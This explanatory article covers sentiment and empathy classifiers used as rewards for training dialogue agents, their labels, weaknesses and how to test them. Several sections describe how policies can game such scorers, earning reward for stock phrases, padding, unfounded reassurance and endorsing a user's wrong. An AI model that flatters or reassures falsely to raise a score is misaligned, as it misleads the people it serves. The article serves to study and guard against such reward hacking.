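# Sentiment and empathy classifiers as rewards for dialogue agents

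## What a sentiment or empathy reward is

A sentiment or empathy reward is a score, computed from the text of a conversation, that developers use to train a dialogue agent (a program that converses with people in writing). The score estimates how positive the agent's words are, how much understanding they express, or how good the user seems to feel afterwards. Researchers have trained language models on such scores since at least 2019, at first to make stories and small talk more cheerful and later to better comfort people in distress.

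A classifier is attractive as a reward mostly because it is cheap and fast, and needs no rater for each reply. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt the model makes during training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used two million episodes to train a model to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Each episode produced a new continuation to score, and hiring people to read them all would be impractical.

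### Classifiers and their outputs

A classifier is a model that takes in a text and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Given the sentence "What a lovely evening", a sentiment classifier with the labels "positive" and "negative" might output 0.99 for "positive". Before that it computes a number without upper or lower limit, the logit z, which the sigmoid function then squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

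p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), or the other way round, z = ln(p / (1 − p))

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 to 0.9, 4.6 to 0.99 and 6.9 to 0.999. Either the probability or the logit can serve as the reward. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than 0.01 to the probability but 2.3 to the logit, so a model rewarded with the logit keeps gaining from extra positive words long after the text is plainly positive. Ziegler and colleagues used the logit, also called the log odds, from a classifier of Amazon reviews.

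### A quarrel at a wedding

An invented case shows what such a score has to tell apart. A man writes to a dialogue agent that he shouted at his sister at her wedding because she had seated him at the back. She has not answered his messages since, and he feels awful. Here are four replies the agent might give him:

- The cheerful reply: "Weddings are such wonderful days! You're going to get through this, and everything will be great. Sending you love and sunshine!"
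- The endorsing reply: "That must be so painful. Anyone would feel hurt to be put at the back at their own sister's wedding. You did nothing wrong, and she owes you a call."
- The candid reply: "Her silence must hurt, and I can see why the seat stung. But shouting at her on her wedding day was unfair to her. You could write and apologise, without asking her for anything back."
- The curt reply: "You were wrong to shout. Apologise and give her time."

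The endorsing reply and the candid reply both contain emotional validation, which acknowledges that his feelings are understandable but leaves open whether he acted rightly. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) lists validation among the common tactics of empathic writing and gives "Everyone has feelings like this" as an example. The endorsing reply goes beyond validation to endorsement by telling him that he is not in the wrong and naming no fault of his. That is false by his own account, and it is also bad advice, since a man who believes his sister owes him a call will wait for it. The candid reply is better because it comforts him just as much and gives him something to do about the quarrel.

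### One training step

Researchers call the model under training the policy. Given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to every reply it could produce. The scorer is whatever model supplies the reward, the number that training tries to make as high as possible. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out, the policy produces replies to a prompt, the scorer gives each a number, and an optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters (the numerical weights inside the model) by a rule of this form:

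change in parameters ∝ A × ∇ log π(reply | conversation)

π(reply | conversation) is the probability the policy gives to the reply, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that reply more likely. A, the advantage, is how far the reward is above or below its usual level. The update makes the reply more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The scorer's number is the rule's only measure of the reply's content. The cycle then repeats with new replies, often for thousands of batches or more.

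Suppose the policy has produced all four replies to the man at the wedding, and an empathy scorer gives the cheerful one 0.5, the endorsing one 0.9, the candid one 0.8 and the curt one 0.2. (These scores are also invented.) The average is 0.6, so the training step makes the endorsing and candid replies more likely and the cheerful and curt ones less likely, which looks like progress.

Three algorithms recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in how they obtain A:

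- REINFORCE, the simplest, subtracts a baseline from the reward, for instance the average reward of the batch.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses a second model that learns to predict the reward, and limits how far one update can usefully shift the probability of a reply.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without the second model: it takes several replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

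In the wedding example, GRPO gives the cheerful reply an advantage of −0.37, the endorsing reply 1.10, the candid reply 0.73 and the curt reply −1.46. Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of the model it started from and helps keep the text fluent.

### Labels or choices

Where a scorer's standard of "good" comes from depends on how its makers built it. They can collect texts with labels attached, such as a review marked "positive" or a reply that a rater marked "highly empathic", and train a classifier to predict the label. Each text then stands alone. Or they can show people two replies to the same message, ask which is better, and train a reward model to give the chosen reply the higher score. In the most common version, which Lambert derives from the Bradley–Terry model of preference, the probability that a person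 prefers reply a to reply b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b)

where σ is the sigmoid function and r_a and r_b are the two scores. Only the difference counts, and adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction as it was. A classifier's 0.9 therefore means something by itself, namely that the text probably carries the label. A reward model's 3.1 means only that a person would pick that reply over one scoring 2.0 about three times in four.

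Ziegler and colleagues built both kinds of scorer for the same task. Alongside the review classifier, they trained a reward model on about 5,000 human choices of the best of four continuations. In separate comparisons of the resulting policies, people preferred the one trained on human choices 77 per cent of the time. The positive text that people wanted evidently differed somewhat from text that is positive by the standard of product reviews. Training on human choices doesn't guarantee candour, though, because a rater who puts himself in the brother's place may well choose the endorsing reply.

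Now that language models follow instructions well, developers can also prompt one to grade each reply, which needs no dedicated training data. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) uses this kind of grader alongside classifiers fitted to 1-to-5 ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1.

### Four places to take the score

Designers choose how to build the scorer and which part of the conversation to score. The second choice has more influence on what the policy learns.

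The easiest option is to score the agent's own text, which in a dialogue means the reply alone. Ziegler and colleagues did something close to this, though their classifier scored a book passage together with its continuation, and there was no user. A designer can take an existing classifier and start training the same day. But the scorer never receives the man's message, so equally cheerful replies about weddings and gardening get the same score.

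An empathy score fixes that problem by judging the reply against the user's message. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, built a classifier that takes a support seeker's post and the response to it as input. It grades the response as showing no, weak or strong empathy on three things: an emotional reaction, an interpretation of what the person feels, and an exploration of what the person has left unsaid. They intended it to give feedback to volunteers on support forums, but a developer can use its output as a reward. The classifier measures expressed empathy, which they point out may differ from the empathy the recipient perceives.

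Later scorers use more of the context. In *Echo-N1* (2025), the reward model infers a profile of the user from the dialogue, then uses it to assess the reply. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, generate a new rubric at every turn, with weights for understanding the user's situation, validating their feelings and helping them act. A language model grades the reply on each criterion, and the weighted sum is the reward. They use such a scorer because emotional support, unlike arithmetic, has no single correct answer to check a reply against.

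A designer can also score the user's next message instead of the agent's reply. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) rewarded their chatbots for the sentiment of that message, which they called elicited sentiment, as well as for the number of words the user typed and for laughter, measured by counting every "ha". This gives the designer evidence from a real person without asking that person to do extra work. Jaques and colleagues argue that asking users to press a button does not scale, and the users in their experiment voted on replies too rarely for the votes to train a good bot.

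Real users are slow, and a half-trained policy may respond badly to someone in distress, so some developers use simulated users instead. A simulated user is a language model that plays a person in conversation and, in some systems, reports an emotion score. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) give each simulated user a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the policy, the simulator writes out some "inner thoughts", updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and writes its next message. The conversation runs for at most ten turns, and the reward is the final emotion score divided by 100. Wang and colleagues used this reward with both PPO and GRPO. They call it "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from reasoning that an engineer can inspect. That is a weaker sense of the word than in mathematics, where anyone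 can check the answer itself.

In *MICA* (2026), the simulator's score measures how much empathy the simulated user still needs, and the reward is the reduction in that score from one turn to the next. A reward based on the level alone would give too much reward to a poor reply that came when the user was already content.

### How the scores would rank the four replies

The table shows how the four wedding replies would probably rank under each type of score, with 1 as the highest. The case is invented, and the ranks are informed guesses. "1 or 2" means a near tie or an order that depends on details of the scorer.

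| Reply | Sentiment of the agent's own text | Empathy judged against his message | Sentiment of his next message | Emotion reported by a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 1 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Endorsing | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Candid | 4 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Curt | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The candid reply does worst when the scorer's only input is the agent's text. Words like "hurt", "stung", "shouting" and "unfair" lower a sentiment score, and it is hard to write honestly about a painful event without them. The cheerful reply avoids these words because it doesn't discuss the event.

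The candid reply scores higher when judged against the man's message, but it gets no credit for its candour. Under the scheme of Sharma and colleagues, "Her silence must hurt" and "That must be so painful" both count as strong interpretations of his feelings. The curt reply scores nothing, because they class responses that only give advice or information as showing no empathy. None of their three measures depends on whether the reply excuses a wrong. A richer scheme could include that, and the one in Huang and colleagues does reward a reply that helps the user see the situation differently. But they also expect validation to take priority early in a distressing conversation, and this is the man's first message. That order is defensible, since many good friends would comfort him first and raise the awkward part two turns later, but the endorsing reply denies that there is anything awkward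 to raise.

His next message is also a poor guide, because it comes too soon. A man who has just read that he was unfair to his sister will probably write something sad or defensive, even if he apologises that evening and she forgives him. He would thank the agent at once for a reply that endorsed what he did.

With a simulated user, the result depends on the user's profile. The candid reply may well rank first if his hidden intention is to find out whether he was at fault, but the endorsing reply will if he wants to hear that he was not. Wang and colleagues instruct their policy to improve the friend's mood or to make the relationship with the friend closer, and neither goal covers the friend's relationships with other people. None of the four scores includes the sister, who has the most at stake after him.

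The candid reply scored a close second and became more likely in the training step above, but this does not last. As the endorsing reply grows more common, a typical group of four will contain three endorsing replies at 0.9 and one candid reply at 0.8. The average is now 0.875, and GRPO gives the candid reply an advantage of −1.73, a heavier penalty than the curt reply received at the start. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage would be the same if the candid reply had scored 0.89. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as widely used, omits the division, so a small gap in score brings only a small penalty, though it still makes the candid reply less likely.

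## What sentiment and empathy classifiers measure and leave out

A classifier learns to predict how its labellers answered a particular question. Developers who use a ready-made classifier as a reward are therefore rewarding their agent according to that question, which for most sentiment classifiers had nothing to do with conversation.

### Sentiment from a word list

The simplest sentiment scorers add up values from a list of words. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, built such a scorer for posts on social media. Ten years later Padula and Soemers (2024), in *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards*, used it as the reward for a model that writes film reviews. To make the list, Hutto and Gilbert had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept the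 7,500 or so that had a non-zero average and on which the raters roughly agreed. "Okay" came out at 0.9, "good" at 1.9, "great" at 3.1 and "horrible" at −2.5. Five rules then adjust the values:

- An exclamation mark makes the score stronger in whichever direction it already points, by about 0.29.
- Capital letters on a word from the list do the same, by about 0.73.
- Words like "extremely" strengthen the word they modify, and words like "marginally" weaken it.
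- A negation among the three words before a listed word reverses its sign.
- "But" halves the values of everything before it and raises the values of everything after it by half.

VADER rescales the total to between −1 and 1 and calls anything above 0.05 positive and anything below −0.05 negative. On tweets, its scores correlated at 0.88 with the average of 20 human raters' scores, about as closely as a single rater's did.

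Suppose a woman writes that her mother died on Tuesday and that she keeps picking up the phone to call her. "That is horrible", a decent start to a reply, totals −2.5 before rescaling. If the agent writes "That is horrible, but you'll be okay" instead, the "but" rule halves the −2.5 to −1.25 and raises the 0.9 for "okay" to 1.35, so the total is 0.1. Nobody can know whether she will be okay, yet adding those four words raises the total by 2.6 points. The rule makes sense for a sentence like "The food was great, but the service was horrible", where the second half usually gives the overall judgment. It works badly for the candid reply to the man at the wedding, because "unfair" follows a "But" and so counts 1.5 times as much.

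### Sentiment from reviews

A trained classifier doesn't need a word list and can take word order into account. These classifiers are usually trained on reviews, because the reviewer's rating can serve as the label. Padula and Soemers tried both VADER and a trained classifier, a version of the small language model DistilBERT further trained on IMDB film reviews.

The label on a film review records whether the reviewer liked the film. In these reviews, words such as "sorry", "painful" and "loss" often signal dislike, as in "sorry I paid to see this" or "painful to watch". A fitting reply to the bereaved woman might be "I'm so sorry. It must be painful every time you reach for the phone." A review classifier will probably give this reply a low score because of "sorry" and "painful", though both words suit the situation. It will also score some replies too high, since reviewers use words like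 "heartbreaking" to praise a good tragedy. Both errors occur because the classifier estimates whether someone liked something, and a reply to a grieving person doesn't express that kind of judgment.

Retraining the classifier on support conversations would teach it the vocabulary used in them, but a label for positive text would still favour cheerful replies over sad ones. A single sentiment score also doesn't show what the feeling is about. Saying "That is horrible" to a grieving daughter is negative about the death but kind to her.

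### Felt, expressed and perceived empathy

Empathy labels are closer than sentiment labels to what a developer of a comforting agent wants, but researchers define empathy in many ways. *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2023), a review, cites a count of 43 separate definitions. Many researchers divide empathy, as *AEQ-Bench* (2026) does, into cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's perspective, and affective empathy, which is responding emotionally to what that person feels.

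For a reward, it matters at least as much who supplied the label. The writer can report what they felt, a third party can judge what the text expresses, and the recipient can say how it came across. These labels often differ. A friend who feels a great deal may write something clumsy, and a company can send a graceful condolence letter without anyone there feeling anything.

*Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories* (Buechel, Buffone and colleagues, 2018) uses writers' ratings of their own feelings to label their messages for empathy. 403 participants each read five news stories from a pool of 418 that two psychology students had picked to arouse empathy. After each story, they rated themselves on a seven-point scale for six empathy words, such as "warm", "tender" and "moved", and eight distress words, such as "troubled" and "alarmed". Then they wrote a message about the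 story as they would to friends. The average of the six empathy ratings is the message's empathy label. Averaging several items gives a more reliable measure than using one, and when Buechel and colleagues repeatedly split the items into random halves, the halves correlated at 0.875 for empathy. The final dataset has 1,860 messages.

Buechel and colleagues argue convincingly that a stranger's rating is only weak evidence of what a writer felt. But the feeling is also hard to predict from the text. Their best model's predictions correlated with the writers' own ratings at 0.404, which accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation. A simpler model that ignored word order reached 0.385. Sedoc, Buechel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Word Ratings for Empathy and Distress from Document-Level User Responses*, later used the same messages to derive empathy ratings for single words automatically,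 because no clear set of words separates empathy from self-focused distress. For example, "warm" and "tender" can indicate empathy on a questionnaire but may describe clothing or food in a message.

Self-reports of this kind are uncommon. Hasan and colleagues list eleven data sets that measure one person's response to something. Only five have labels from the person measured. Four of those are editions of the news-story collection, and the fifth consists of brain scans. Such labels would also make an odd reward for a dialogue agent. A scorer trained on them estimates how much compassion a person who had written the agent's reply would have reported. The participants were writing to friends about strangers in the news, so no message in the collection is a reply to someone in trouble.

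### Scoring a reply with EPITOME

Sharma and colleagues labelled expressed empathy instead. Their framework, EPITOME, adapts scales designed for face-to-face therapy to written exchanges. Each of its three mechanisms is scored 0 for no empathy, 1 for weak empathy and 2 for strong empathy. The examples in the table all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

| Mechanism | What counts | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
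|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Warmth, compassion or concern on the helper's part | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | An understanding of what the seeker feels or is going through | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | An attempt to find out what the seeker has not said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

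A strong expression generally states explicitly what a weak one only hints at. An interpretation can also be rated strong if the helper describes a similar experience of their own. A response that does none of this scores 0.

The candid reply to the man at the wedding scores 2 for interpretations because it includes "Her silence must hurt". It scores 0 on the other two measures because the agent expresses no concern of its own and asks no questions. The total of 2 out of 6 is above the average of 1.09 that Sharma and colleagues found on TalkLife, a peer-support network.

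Adding "Everything will be fine" to the end raises the total to 3, because the framework uses that sentence as an example of a weak emotional reaction. Nobody knows whether it is true, since the sister has not answered him. Replacing the sentence about his shouting being unfair to her with "You did nothing wrong" leaves the total at 3. The reply now contains an unfounded reassurance and a false statement, yet it scores higher than the honest version.

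This happens because each of EPITOME's questions is about whether the response contains something. An extra sentence can raise the score by adding what was missing, but it can't lower the score unless it is abusive. For the same reason, the three strong examples in the table together score a perfect 6, and would pass as a reply to almost any unhappy message. This wasn't a defect in the original use, because a volunteer who gets the score as feedback still has the seeker's problem in mind, while a policy has only the score to guide it.

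### From EPITOME's labels to a classifier

The labelled data are 10,143 pairs of posts and responses from TalkLife and 55 mental health forums on Reddit. Eight freelancers labelled the pairs and highlighted the words that justified each label, after training that included phone calls and feedback on practice posts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.69, compared with about 0.60 in earlier studies of face-to-face therapy. Trained people can therefore apply the scheme fairly consistently, but their agreement doesn't show whether the seekers would have agreed with them.

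The classifier uses two copies of RoBERTa, a language model that turns each word of a text into a vector (a list of numbers). One copy encodes the seeker's post and the other encodes the response. If S and R are the resulting tables of vectors, with one row per word, the next step computes

H = R + softmax(R Sᵀ / √768) S

Each entry of R Sᵀ measures how well one word of the response matches one word of the post, and 768 is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns these entries into weights that add up to 1 for each word of the response. Each word of the response then has a weighted mix of information from the post added to its own vector. One output layer predicts the level from H, and a second marks the words that justify it. Sharma and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each mechanism.

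On TalkLife responses not used in training, the classifiers were right about 80 per cent of the time for emotional reactions, 88 per cent for interpretations and 87 per cent for explorations. These figures somewhat overstate the classifiers' ability, because most responses contain no empathy of a given sort, and a program that always answered 0 would have been right 52, 79 and 73 per cent of the time. The macro-F1 score, which gives the three levels equal weight, was 0.74, 0.67 and 0.73. It was lowest for interpretations, where only 178 of the 7,062 TalkLife responses had the label "weak".

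The classifier typically made two kinds of mistake. It sometimes failed to detect a short "Sorry to hear that!" when a lot of instructions followed, and it misclassified phrases like "You are not alone" as strong interpretations. If the output is used as a reward, both errors favour stock phrases over replies that offer brief sympathy and then practical advice.

It is also unclear how much the seeker's post contributes to the classifier's predictions. When Sharma and colleagues trained a version without it, accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points on any mechanism, though macro-F1 for explorations on Reddit fell by eight points. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues tested the use of context directly in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context* (2023). They took 1,000 small-talk exchanges and 1,000 technical support exchanges about the Ubuntu operating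 system, and inserted phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "What happened?" into the responses, where they made no sense. The classifier found emotional reactions in 997 of the small-talk exchanges and 992 of the technical ones, and explorations in 969 and 994. It found fewer interpretations, 695 and 444, but these counts rose to 990 and 989 when Lee and colleagues always used the phrase "I feel the same way".

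The labellers had judged each response against the post, as the definition of expressed empathy requires, but the classifier evidently learned a shortcut. In ordinary support conversations, "I'm sorry" nearly always responds to something sad, so the phrase alone is enough to predict the label. The shortcut causes few errors on a test set of human responses, but a policy trained on the classifier's score can earn reward for using such phrases where they don't fit. Newer tests check for this weakness. *AEQ-Bench*, which covers models that handle speech as well as text, places the same utterance in different contexts that change its meaning.

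### What recipients perceive

Even a classifier that perfectly reproduced the labellers' judgement would not measure how the recipient felt about a response. Sharma and colleagues chose not to ask seekers, because asking people in distress for ratings is difficult and ethically risky, but they did compare the classifier's scores with what seekers went on to do in 235,000 TalkLife interactions. Strong emotional reactions and interpretations were associated with more likes. Seekers were also 79 per cent more likely to follow a helper within a day if the response had scored at least 1 in total. Strong explorations got 44 per cent fewer likes than responses without any, but 47 per cent more replies, because people answer good questions. Using likes as the reward would therefore teach the policy to stop asking questions.

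*From Measurement to Expertise* draws on a collection of 672 conversations with an AI assistant. Participants stated before each conversation how much empathy they wanted, and afterwards rated how much they had perceived. Perceived empathy correlated strongly with satisfaction (0.64), but the same person gave both ratings after the same conversation, so general pleasure or annoyance could account for part of the correlation. The ratings from beforehand are perhaps more useful, because they show that people wanted much more empathy for personal problems and distressing situations than for learning a skill or thinking through a work assignment. A reward that always increases with empathy is therefore wrong for conversations about skills and work assignments.

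### What the labels leave out

The man at the wedding needs several things from a reply that a label for the empathy of a text does not record:

- **Whether the reply is true.** EPITOME's labellers answered questions about warmth, understanding and curiosity. They had no way to check whether everything would be fine, and nobody asked them to.
- **Whether he deserves agreement.** A labeller has his side of the story only. He happens to admit that he shouted, but another man might leave that out, and then even a careful labeller could not tell that "You did nothing wrong" was false.
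- **Whether he is better off next week.** The nearest thing in Sharma and colleagues' data is whether the seeker followed the helper within 24 hours. Research on therapy has to measure outcomes separately. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), a language model grades the therapist's empathy on four components, and a statistical model then tests how empathy relates to client outcomes.
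- **Whether he wanted comfort at all.** He may have come for help in wording an apology. Among the collections described here, only the one with ratings from before the conversation has any information about this.

A developer could fill one of these gaps by adding a second scorer for factual claims. Others are harder to fill, because a week is a very long delay for a training loop and the developer has no way to get the sister's account.

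### Whether to call it empathy

There is a reasonable case for dropping the word "empathy". Hall and Schwartz, who study the concept, point out that people use the word for a wide range of feelings, behaviours and skills, and suggest that it may not always be the most helpful term. Research on language models supports their view. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022) found studies that never define empathy and some that associate it with politeness. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, surveyed 21 dialogue systems and found that their developers tended to rely on a single empathy score that others could not reproduce. Empathy is also usually defined as understanding a person's perspective or responding to their feelings. Both happen within a person, and a classifier's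 output about a text is not evidence of either.

Better labels partly solve this problem. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) rates data sets by how directly their labels connect to the underlying definition of empathy, and it rates labels that cover several empathic behaviours above a single overall rating. EPITOME has this advantage because it gives each behaviour its own level. But reinforcement learning needs one number, and a developer who adds the levels together loses most of the detail. A total of 2 may mean one strong interpretation, or a vague reassurance and a vague question.

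The main reply to the sceptics is that users encounter only expressed empathy. Even when a human volunteer replies on a support forum, the user sees only the words, and the words can help. Sharma and colleagues cite psychotherapy research in which expressed empathy correlates strongly with good outcomes, and they treat it as a credible substitute for asking the client. This reply seems right for what human helpers write, and "expressed empathy" is a fair name for what the labellers judged. But the name is too generous for the output of a classifier that labels 992 of 1,000 exchanges about Ubuntu as containing an emotional reaction.

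The psychotherapy evidence is also weaker support for a reward than it looks, because it comes from human therapists. A therapist who tells a client "this must be terrifying" has usually spent some time finding out what the client is afraid of. The benefit may come from that work, and the sentence may only be a sign that the therapist did it. A policy trained on the score gets the same reward for the sentence whether or not the rest of the reply fits the user's situation.

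## Testing a scorer before training against it

A developer can find many of these faults before training by running the scorer on replies that people have already judged. This takes a few hundred texts and very little computing, which is much less work than training a policy and then finding that it tells every user "this must be terrifying".

### Agreement with people on pairs of replies

The basic test uses pairs of replies to the same message. People decide which reply in each pair is more empathic, and the scorer is right if it gives that reply the higher score. This matches how training uses the scorer, since each update depends on how a reply's score compares with those of other replies.

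Pairs also get round a problem with human ratings. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, a study mainly of whether training for warmth makes models less accurate, found that raters applied very different standards to the same text. Both the average and the spread of their scores varied from person to person, but they tended to agree on which reply to a question was the more empathic. Shi and colleagues therefore used pairs to compare seven scorers:

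- **An earlier warmth score**, which Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, built to study how people perceive the language of AI models. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to compare how likely a text is after "The friend said" and after "The stranger said".
- **Four evaluators that Shi and colleagues trained** on about 45,000 texts with empathy ratings. One sorts a text into five levels and another predicts the rating directly. A third also learns to rank a more empathic rewrite of a text above a less empathic one. The fourth is the same as the third, except that its training ratings run from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of from 0 to 1.
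- **Two general language models**, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to grade each reply.

In its simplest form, the warmth score is

warmth(text) = log [ P("The friend said" + text) / P("The stranger said" + text) ]

The full version adds up the probabilities for four warm speakers (friend, lover, mentor and idol) and four cold ones (stranger, enemy, examiner and dictator), and uses only the first 300 characters of the text.

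The training texts for the four evaluators came from several collections, including messages about news stories like those of Buechel and colleagues and conversations that users had rated themselves. Shi and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to between 0 and 1. A rating of 0.7 may therefore describe what the writer felt in one text and what a user perceived in another.

To make the pairs, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write an empathic and an unempathic reply to each question, with similar practical content. GPT-4o-mini added a short neutral reply. This produced about 1,000 cases, some about everyday problems and others with checkable answers, such as sums and trivia. An automatic check ensured that the intended reply was the more empathic one. Shi and colleagues then balanced the lengths of the two main replies and toned down stock apologies and reassurances. Three to five people rated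 each reply from 1 to 5, and the median rating determined the order. For each question, the scorers had to reproduce that order in two pairs, which compared the empathic reply with the unempathic one and with the neutral one.

The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each scorer agreed with the human order, rounded to whole numbers.

| Scorer | All pairs | Empathic v. unempathic, similar length | Empathic v. short neutral | Everyday questions | Verifiable questions |
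|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier warmth score | 31 | 51 | 12 | 25 | 44 |
| Five-level classifier | 76 | 61 | 91 | 70 | 88 |
| Rating predictor | 78 | 58 | 97 | 75 | 83 |
| Rating predictor with ranking | 78 | 58 | 98 | 76 | 83 |
| The same, narrower ratings | 70 | 55 | 85 | 75 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 57 | 99 | 74 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 60 | 100 | 77 | 85 |

In the first column, three of the trained evaluators do about as well as much larger general models. On held-out texts from the training collections, however, the plain rating predictor's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.82, while the version with ranking reached only 0.69. A developer who went by that correlation would have rejected the version with ranking, even though it does equally well on pairs.

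The developer also has to choose whose judgement the scorer should match. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared ratings by crowd workers and experts on 21 components of empathy. Agreement between the two groups, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.1 to 0.63 with a median of 0.33, and the crowd workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of the components. Lay raters are the natural choice for judging how a reply comes across to an ordinary user, but a weaker one for teaching a policy good support, because the policy would learn from people who are more easily satisfied than experts.

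### Pairs matched for length and content

The 78 per cent for GPT-4o is the average of 57 per cent on replies of similar length and 99 per cent against short neutral replies. The second figure is weak evidence that GPT-4o recognises empathy, because the empathic reply in those pairs was also the longer one. A rule that always chose the longer reply would get nearly all of those pairs right and perhaps half of the similar-length pairs. Its overall score would be 70 to 75 per cent, close to the trained evaluators, without measuring empathy.

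The matched pairs are a better test, and no scorer got more than 61 per cent of them right. Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements, so random guessing would get a little under 50 per cent right. One of their everyday examples shows why the pairs are hard. A user has packed all the forks before moving house and cannot eat a takeaway. The empathic reply acknowledges the frustration and ends with "Don't be too hard on yourself". The unempathic one begins "These things happen to everyone". Both suggest using chopsticks or asking a neighbour, and some people would find the second just as kind.

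The verifiable questions produced clearer contrasts. In one, a user who has taken up gardening to cope with a bad time asks how many flowers they have planted. The empathic reply congratulates them on the garden, while the other calculates the number. On matched pairs like this, the six newer scorers matched human judgements 65 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for everyday questions. The lower agreement on everyday questions is a problem for anyone building a comforting agent, because its conversations will mostly resemble them.

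Some of the disagreement probably comes from the human ratings. No participant rated two replies to the same question, so ordering a pair means comparing scores from different people, and Shi and colleagues say that people use the scale differently. With only three to five raters per reply, a few strict ones could reverse the order of two similar replies. A developer who repeats the test should have a second group rate some of the pairs to measure how often people agree with each other, because a scorer is unlikely to agree with them more often than that.

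*From Measurement to Expertise* reports a similar gap between easy and hard contrasts. A preference model clearly separated conversations that GPT-4o had rewritten to be empathic from those it had made unempathic. But when a related model predicted real users' ratings of real conversations, its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at only 0.43.

The warmth score has the opposite length problem. It matched people's choices on only 12 per cent of the pairs with a short neutral reply, so it nearly always gave the short reply the higher score. Shi and colleagues illustrate this in an appendix with eight phrases they wrote. "OK." scores 0.153 and "Just OK." scores 0.187. "That sounds really tough" scores 0.124, and adding an apology and an offer to listen lowers the score to 0.091.

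Eight phrases are weak evidence, but the scores of full-length replies fit the same pattern. When Shi and colleagues later applied the warmth score to answers from nine models, the averages were between 0.009 and 0.015, less than a tenth of the score for "OK." Training a policy on this score would therefore reward very short replies.

The score had passed an earlier test, in which Cheng and colleagues had four students label texts as warm or cold. The texts labeled warm scored significantly higher on average. But it is much easier for a score to differ on average between groups of unrelated texts than to rank two replies to the same person correctly, and reinforcement learning depends on that ranking.

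### Text from another domain

A scorer can do well on one kind of conversation and badly on another. On pairs with a short neutral reply, the trained evaluator with the narrower range of ratings agreed with people 99 per cent of the time for everyday problems, but only 58 per cent for verifiable ones. If Shi and colleagues had tested it only on everyday problems, they would have missed this weakness.

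The test set should come from the conversations the agent will have, including those that call for little empathy. An agent for office workers will get requests to shorten an email as well as complaints about a manager. The EPITOME classifier would fail such a test, since a misplaced "I'm sorry" fooled it in exchanges about Ubuntu. The test set should also match the users' language and culture. Shi and colleagues trained and tested their evaluators mainly on English texts, many in the style of counselling, and warn that the results may not carry over.

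### The same text about different groups

This test uses copies of a conversation that differ only in who the people are. In the wedding example, a woman could have shouted at her sister, or the man could have shouted at his brother, who was marrying another man. Names, religions and nationalities can differ too. The reply stays the same except for words that must change for grammar, so its score should be nearly the same. The developer then compares the average scores for each group and looks for pairs with a large gap.

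Cheng and colleagues offer indirect evidence that a warmth score could fail here. They used the same formula to measure how feminine a text sounds, with "She said" and "He said" as the two phrases, and to measure social status, with pairs of verbs such as "demanded" and "asked". In language model outputs, a more human-like tone correlated with warmth, femininity and low status. This suggests that a policy rewarded for sounding warm might also drift towards language that GPT-2 associates with women and with people of low status. It does not show that the score changes with the person a text is about, because the study measured only how a text sounds.

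Under GRPO, the harm from a scorer's bias against a demographic group depends on whether the bias applies to the user's message or to the reply. A fixed penalty for messages from Muslim users cancels out, because it equally lowers the score of every reply sampled for the same message. But if a scorer penalizes "your wife" in a reply to a woman, replies that avoid the phrase score higher, and the policy learns to be vague about her marriage. The test should therefore include both replies that mention the demographic group and replies that don't.

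### Padded replies

The tests so far use replies that someone wrote without trying to exploit the scorer. Training rewards a policy for any reply that scores well, whether or not it is good, so the developer should also try to cheat the scorer. The simplest way is to add text that makes a reply longer or more flattering but no better, and see whether the score rises.

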